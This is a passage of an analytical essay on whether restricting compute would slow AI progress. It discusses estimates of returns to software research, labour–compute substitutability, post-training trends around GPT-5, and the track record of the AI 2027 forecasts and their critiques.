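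The researchers had only an average rate of improvement and the number of people publishing in each field for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical solver. Their median estimates of returns in these fields are all above 1, but the differences from 1 are not statistically significant. For the US economy as a whole, their median is about 0.25. Software research therefore seems to have much higher returns than research in general.

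Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, add an estimate of r for language models. When they measure research by the number of published papers, the whole 90% interval lies above 1. But counting papers in one field misses ideas from others, such as residual connections, which came to language models from computer vision.

A second estimate therefore uses OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency for language models roughly tripled each year. If compute makes up about two thirds of research spending, these figures give an r of about 0.96. The true value may be higher, because the estimate leaves out academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly.

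An r of 0.96 applies when labour and compute grow together, but under a growth stop only labour grows. If labour accounts for a third of the research input, Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction multiplies r by a third, which brings all their estimates below 1.

This conclusion depends on how fast software is improving. Epoch AI's more recent best guess is tenfold a year, for which the same calculation gives an r of 2.0 before the correction and 0.67 after. Software would have to improve about 32-fold a year for the corrected r to reach 1, which is high but within Epoch's 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

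### How far labour can replace experiments

Multiplying by labour's share is correct only for one particular degree of substitution between labour and compute. Economists describe the general case with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = [a × X^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is the combined research input, X is experiment compute, L is human and AI labour, and a is the weight on compute. Software improves in proportion to F^λ. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how well compute and labour can replace each other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

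If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can raise F without limit. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits how large F can get. If σ equals 1, the function is Cobb-Douglas, F = X^a × L^(1−a), which Ho and Whitfill's correction uses.

In the table, labour increases 100-fold from a baseline of one unit of each input, with equal weights. The last column shows the effect of then cutting experiment compute to a tenth while labour stays at the higher level.

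| σ | ρ | F with 100 times the labour | Ceiling on F with unlimited labour | Loss of F from a tenfold cut in experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 35 | None | 7% |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | None | 68% |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 | 83% |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 88% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2 | 90% |

If researchers and experiment compute are close substitutes, a hundredfold larger workforce makes research 35 times as productive, and a shortage of experiment compute barely slows it. If they are strong complements, the same workforce only doubles the research input, and the company loses nearly all of that input if it can't run experiments. A real cut would do more damage in the first row than the table shows, because AI researchers also need chips to run.

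Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the requirements for an explosion on fixed chips depend on σ. When σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, and when σ equals 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. When σ is below 1, improvements must get easier as software advances. They find this implausible, since human researchers alone could then set off an explosion. Progress can still speed up when σ is below 1, but only until it reaches the ceiling.

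In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, as in Davidson's model and GATE, tasks that only people can do impose a similar ceiling until AI does all the research. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, the ceiling is fourfold when AI does half the tasks and 100-fold when it does 90%.

### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, this price change leads it to buy so much more compute that staff take a smaller share of its budget, whereas staff take a larger share if the two are complements. The companies' compute per employee rose by more than the relative price of compute fell, which gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34).

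In another version of the model, Whitfill and Wu replaced total experiment compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to staff, even though compute became cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

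Both estimates rest on only 27 annual observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption is especially damaging to the version based on large experiments, because it fixes the number of those experiments in advance.

The evidence for close substitution also has problems. Adding training compute to the equation changed σ, which should not have happened if that version of the model were correct. Whitfill and Wu report similar results in all their checks, but the higher estimate fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when they calculated compute prices differently.

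### The argument over compute bottlenecks

Before these estimates existed, an Epoch AI article used a σ of 0.7 from US manufacturing to argue that complementarity this strong would end a software intelligence explosion before software became ten times as efficient. In reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that a σ of 0.7 would limit software progress to about six times its current pace, no matter how many AI researchers a company had or how capable they were.

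Forethought considers a limit below tenfold implausible. Very capable researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. Manufacturing studies typically compare cases where the ratio of labour to capital differs only about twofold, whereas AI could increase research labour by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them more capable. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.

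Forethought also argues that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Sceptics reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, so they need more compute as those runs grow. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

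That answer is weaker for a leading company whose experiment budget has grown along with its training runs, since it may never have faced a shortage. The historical record also fits the sceptics' view. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. Ho and Whitfill add that some experiments must run in sequence, so even unlimited researchers could not finish them all at once.

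Forethought guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. It expects bottlenecks in this range to matter little until AI has increased research labour by about five orders of magnitude. The formula suggests they would matter sooner, since with 1,000 times the labour, F rises 32-fold at ρ = 0 but only about tenfold at ρ = −0.2.

The result is also sensitive to the weight on compute, which Forethought sets at one half. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32-fold to 7.6-fold. The AI Futures Model caps the contribution of coding labour at 15-fold, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.26 with equal weights, although better research taste can raise progress further in that model.

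Forethought tentatively estimates a 10 to 40% chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude of effective compute within a year without more hardware. In a separate study of how large an intelligence explosion might be, it estimates about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

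### Whether AI progress can already sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback without first deciding how well labour replaces compute. They ask how much one extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index adds to a company's research effort. For progress to accelerate with compute and human labour held constant, this must hold:

r × (research effort gained per point) × (points gained from better software) > 1

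The return on software research, r, is set at about 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Making software 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on the natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points. Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, so the feedback is about 60% as strong as it would have to be.

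Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also describes human tasks, which are only part of research effort. METR's tests on speeding up the training of a small language model also suggest that the figure is too high. AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human labour kept producing gains at about $2,500 per 1% increase in speed.

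But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the latest nine points, each would have added about 17%, enough to pass the threshold. The conclusion also depends on software efficiency tripling each year, a figure that covers only pretraining. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year while inputs tripled, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, below the estimated gain. Cunningham and colleagues say that the feedback is strengthening and that self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future.

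Their calculation holds compute constant, so it is closer to a world with a growth stop than to the current one. Without a restriction, more capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. This economic feedback could make progress accelerate even if software feedback alone is too weak to do so. In that case, a growth stop would prevent the acceleration, not just slow it.

A growth stop could also prevent an explosion if the best algorithms work only in large training runs, as some research on past innovations suggests. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

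capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until T grows, so capability stops at T² no matter how productive AI researchers are. But companies may have developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected to have the compute. Under a lasting restriction, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, and this change in research direction might still allow acceleration.

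### Sensitivity of a tenfold cut

A cut in compute gives a narrower range of results than a growth stop, because it reduces training directly as well as slowing software research. The table uses the formula derived earlier from the AI Futures Model's equations, N = 10^((λ+β)/(1+β)). N is how many times longer each stage of development takes after a tenfold cut than after a freeze alone, and λ is again the gain from more experiment compute.

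| Gain from experiment compute (λ) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 |

The largest value is 2.5 times the smallest, while the delays from a growth stop in the first table differed by a factor of more than 40. Higher values of either exponent make the cut more effective.

The formula applies only while compute stays frozen, and it doesn't describe the period just after the cut, when training slows by the full factor of ten.

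It also treats λ as constant, which could be a large error. In the production function table, when AI labour is abundant, cutting experiment compute by 90% reduces the research input by 7% if labour is a close substitute for compute and by more than 80% if the two are complements.

AI labour also depends on chips, which the formula leaves out. Suppose research effort rises with the number of AI researchers to the power μ (mu), in addition to its response to experiments. The researchers run on the company's own chips and software, and the same derivation gives

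N = 10^((λ+β)/(1+β−μ))

With λ at 0.4 and β at 1, raising μ from 0 to 0.2 increases the slowdown from a factor of 5.0 to 6.0, which matches the median in the AI Futures Project's simulations. If λ and μ add up to 1, a company with a tenth of the chips takes every step at a tenth of the speed, so the slowdown is exactly tenfold for any value of β.

This remains true when μ is larger than β, the condition for a software intelligence explosion on fixed chips in this version of the law. After the cut, an explosion that would have taken one year still happens, but it takes ten.

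## Whether the models overstate the effect of compute restrictions

All these estimates come from models in which compute is the main input, so cutting compute has to slow progress in them, and the only question is by how much. Software efficiency provides no independent check on the models, because researchers can't observe it directly and instead infer it from the growth in capability that compute doesn't explain. If AI improves faster than expected on the same compute, a modeller records a rise in software efficiency, and the equation E = C × S still holds.

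Researchers can use evidence to test the law that governs software progress, including how strongly progress depends on compute. But the historical record is a poor test because AI companies increased their compute, staff, data and spending at the same time, which makes their separate effects hard to measure.

### One history, several explanations

OpenAI's history, used earlier to estimate the returns to software research, illustrates the problem. Each rule in the table exactly fits that history, in which compute spending grew 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. The last column assumes that compute stops growing while staff keeps growing at the old rate.

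| What drives software progress | Returns that fit the past | Software growth long after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0.84 | Close to zero |
| Two thirds compute, one third staff | 0.96 | 1.3-fold a year |
| Staff alone | 1.32 | 3-fold a year |

If staff alone drive progress, a growth stop doesn't slow software at all. The yearly totals can't show which rule is right.

Training data is another possible explanation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland notes that the AI Futures Model implicitly assumes data improves in proportion to algorithms. If a company is mainly short of good data, losing chips slows its progress less than the model implies.

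### GPT-5 and the size of training runs

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a test of the link between training compute and capability. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it probably took less compute to train. Each earlier GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, a GPT-5 that continued this pattern would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining.

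Epoch AI attributes the reversal to a change in post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers improve a model's performance on particular kinds of tasks. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make extra post-training far more productive, which led to reasoning models. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a company that once needed to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

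OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks this would have taken too much time or experiment compute, and OpenAI was under pressure because Anthropic's models were better at coding. OpenAI also didn't have enough suitable training data. It therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could.

The equation E = C × S can fit this case if the new methods are counted as a roughly tenfold gain in software efficiency. But a cap slightly below GPT-4.5's training compute would probably not have delayed GPT-5, although a model that assumed steady software progress would have predicted a delay.

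A limit on total compute might well have delayed GPT-5. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments. GPT-5's development therefore weakens the argument for capping single training runs, but it fits models in which software progress depends on experiment compute.

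Pretraining had not stopped working either, but post-training was a cheaper way to improve models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, did at least as well as that trend predicted.

Developers can scale up post-training only so far before it adds substantially to total training compute. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, they can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. A cap on the compute used in a single training run might have little effect for the first year and a larger effect afterwards.

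Progress after GPT-4.5 allows a rougher test. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's best guess, with very wide uncertainty, was that no leading company had completed a substantially larger training run in the year since GPT-4.5's release (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). Yet METR's 50% time horizon rose from about 110 minutes for o3 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten months later.

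Under the rule that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, ten times the training compute would lengthen the horizon 2.8-fold, but the horizon grew 6.5-fold from o3 to Opus 4.6. Software would have had to improve about sixfold in ten months if Opus 4.6 used ten times as much training compute as o3, and about 60-fold if it used the same amount. METR's measurement is too uncertain to establish that software improved this much, since at the bottom of its interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 hours) a tenfold increase in compute would explain the whole gain.

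### Adaptation and new methods

Most of the models also assume that a shortage of compute doesn't change what researchers work on. In practice, companies with few chips look for methods that need fewer. A commenter on *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that an updated DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 each used 100 to 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Both are sparse, meaning that only a small part of the network processes each piece of text. The commenter estimates that sparsity roughly doubled their effective compute, but that other inefficiencies partly offset this gain, leaving GPT-4.5 with 70 to 140 times as much. By these estimates, sparsity made up for only a small part of the shortage, so Chinese models' short lag behind American ones needs other explanations, such as distillation.

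Compute restrictions could have much less effect if a new approach to AI needed far less compute. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued that researchers would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case limits on large data centres would buy time but might not be enough. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress has depended on scale, which makes such a discovery less likely. A third said that if the American and Chinese governments both had such an algorithm, either could run it in secret.

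Such a discovery would shorten the longest projected delays the most. In the earlier example with four orders of magnitude to cross, a growth stop lengthened the wait from 4 years to 43. If there were also a 5% chance each year of a discovery that reached the milestone without more compute, the expected delay would fall from 39 years to 14. By the same calculation, a one-year delay would fall only to about 0.8 years. The 5% is arbitrary, but any constant yearly chance would produce the same pattern.

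### Why the delay could be longer

Some omissions make the models understate the effect instead. Outsiders generally guess that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all build on the same base model, the network that pretraining produces, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If so, OpenAI made much of its recent progress without pretraining a new base model. But if a future capability needed a new one, a four-month pretraining run would take 40 months on a tenth of the compute, unless the developer made the run smaller. The AI Futures Model's sixfold slowdown doesn't account for the need to pretrain a new base model.

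The model also omits AI's help with designing and making chips, an effect that can be roughly sized from Lifland's own forecasts. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland's personal median for Automated Coder in January 2026 was 1.5 years later than the model's. His median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 1.5 years earlier, because he thought that automating hardware research and the wider economy would speed up takeoff. The gap between his two medians was therefore about three years shorter than in the model. A growth stop would prevent much of that speedup, so by his estimates the model could understate by up to three years how much the stop would lengthen takeoff. Davidson's model avoids this error because it includes automated hardware research.

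Restrictions might also reduce investment. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which has lately risen by about 15 points a year. If that relationship held and a restriction halved the index's growth, revenue would grow about threefold a year instead of tenfold. Companies would then have less money for salaries, data and any chips they could still buy. But scarcity could raise the price of AI services, which would offset part of the lost revenue.

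The effect on talent is harder to predict. Researchers with too few chips might leave the field, or they might concentrate on making algorithms more efficient. In the OpenAI example, if compute and staff both drive progress, software keeps improving 1.3-fold a year after compute stops growing, but only because the workforce keeps growing. If hiring stopped too, software growth would eventually fall towards zero.

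### Whether compute would fall and stay down

Arguments for restricting compute often combine three claims: that compute drives capability, that a restriction would reduce compute, and that the reduction would last. The models cover only the first. A modeller who sets compute growth to zero assumes that everyone complies and that the policy never ends.

The table varies those assumptions in the example with four orders of magnitude and λ and β at 0.3. It again leaves out growth in the number of researchers and AI's help with research.

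| What happens to compute | Years to the milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4 | None |
| Growth stops completely and permanently | 43 | 39 years |
| Evasion lets compute grow 26% a year | 12 | 8 years |
| Growth stops for five years, then resumes from the same level | 8.4 | 4.4 years |
| Use of new chips stops for five years while chips accumulate | 5 | 1 year |

The relation between compute and capability is the same in every row, yet the delay ranges from one year to 39. Under a complete stop, software progress slows so much that the later part of the wait takes decades. If evasion lets compute grow at a fifth of the normal rate, most of the delay disappears, because a small but steady supply of extra chips allows larger training runs and keeps software improving.

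A modeller could include evasion by specifying how many chips people would smuggle, rent abroad or make in secret. That number would have to come from evidence about enforcement and politics. The history of export controls provides some evidence for restrictions on one country, but there is no evidence for a worldwide stop.

### The record of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has tested its forecasts more openly than most forecasters. In February 2026, it estimated that the measures it tracked were advancing at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*.

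| Measure | Forecast in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Compute growth was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so counting every prediction equally raised the average pace to 75% and the median to 84%. The project preferred to average across categories because most of its uncertainty about timelines concerns how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Modellers also need to know this relationship to estimate the effect of a compute restriction.

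The forecasts were therefore more accurate about compute than about what companies would achieve with it. Each unit of compute may have produced less capability than the scenario assumed, or progress may have been slower because training runs stayed the same size.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimated pace to 70–90% in August. This grade is not directly comparable to the earlier one, because the update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects as the scenario describes, which it counted as a clear miss.

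### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal examined the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. One version of that model extended METR's time-horizon trend and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then even if it starts at a few nanoseconds. titotal also showed that very different curves fit the same data and give dates for superhuman coding that range from within a year to never.

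In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that many curves fit the data and acknowledged several errors. Correcting the main error titotal found would have made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. That correction, others prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and some minor changes of their own moved the median with Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

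They defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and that the horizon can become infinite at a finite amount of effective compute only if its growth accelerates. They also thought an imperfect model was better than intuition alone.

This disagreement affects the estimated delay from restrictions as well as the forecast dates. Suppose AI must go from one-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, which takes 11 doublings, and the first doubling needs 0.375 OOM of effective compute. If every doubling needs the same amount, the total is 4.1 OOMs. If each needs 10% less than the last, the total is 2.6 OOMs. Under the assumptions in the previous section's table, a growth stop delays the milestone by 43 years in the first case and 12 years in the second.

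The project has since reduced its reliance on this curve by adding two other ways to set the requirement for Automated Coder. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other uses company revenue. Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave nearly the same date and became somewhat more confident. But he chose the parameters for all three, and the team acknowledges in the update that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views.

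### How much the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project has published a history of both men's median dates for artificial general intelligence.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Both changes are larger than the roughly two-year delay that Cotra's framework and Whitfill and colleagues' model imply for a tenfold cut in compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that Davidson's Full Takeoff Model appears to have had serious errors in some key parameters, and that fixing them would move its median from around 2040 to around 2030.

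An error in the forecast date partly cancels out of the estimated delay, because the delay is the difference between two runs that contain the same error. The estimate still depends on the forecast date, however. In the AI Futures Model, a freeze at the start of 2027 delays Automated Coder by nine years if the milestone was due in 2030, but probably by only one or two years if it was due in mid-2028.

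Changes to a model's structure can matter as much as changes to its dates. Until 2026, the AI Futures Model left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI with new algorithms. Adding this retraining time made very fast takeoffs less likely. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* warns that the model may omit other steps like this.

### What accurate forecasts would show

If every prediction in *AI 2027* had come true, this would show that its forecasts of compute growth and the accompanying progress were accurate when staff, data and spending also grew, but it would not show what happens when compute alone stops growing. The three rules fitted to OpenAI's history would all predict correctly until a restriction began, and would then give completely different predictions.

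Inaccurate forecasts would not show that compute restrictions fail, because a forecaster can misjudge a benchmark or investors' enthusiasm and still be right about how research depends on compute. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. If governments restricted compute, that condition would no longer hold, and the forecasts could not be graded in the usual way.

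Experiments that changed the supply of compute while keeping everything else the same would provide better evidence. The AI Futures Project relies instead on researchers' opinions about how much they could achieve with more or less compute. Estimates of how much AI speeds up programming suggest that opinions are a weak substitute for an experiment. METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools found that experienced developers took longer when they could use AI, whereas the median estimate in a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff was a twofold speedup. The tools and settings differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

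An AI company could run a similar trial by randomly giving some research teams less compute for several months and comparing their progress with that of the other teams. The trial would measure the immediate effect of scarce compute on research, but not how a whole industry would adapt to years of scarcity.
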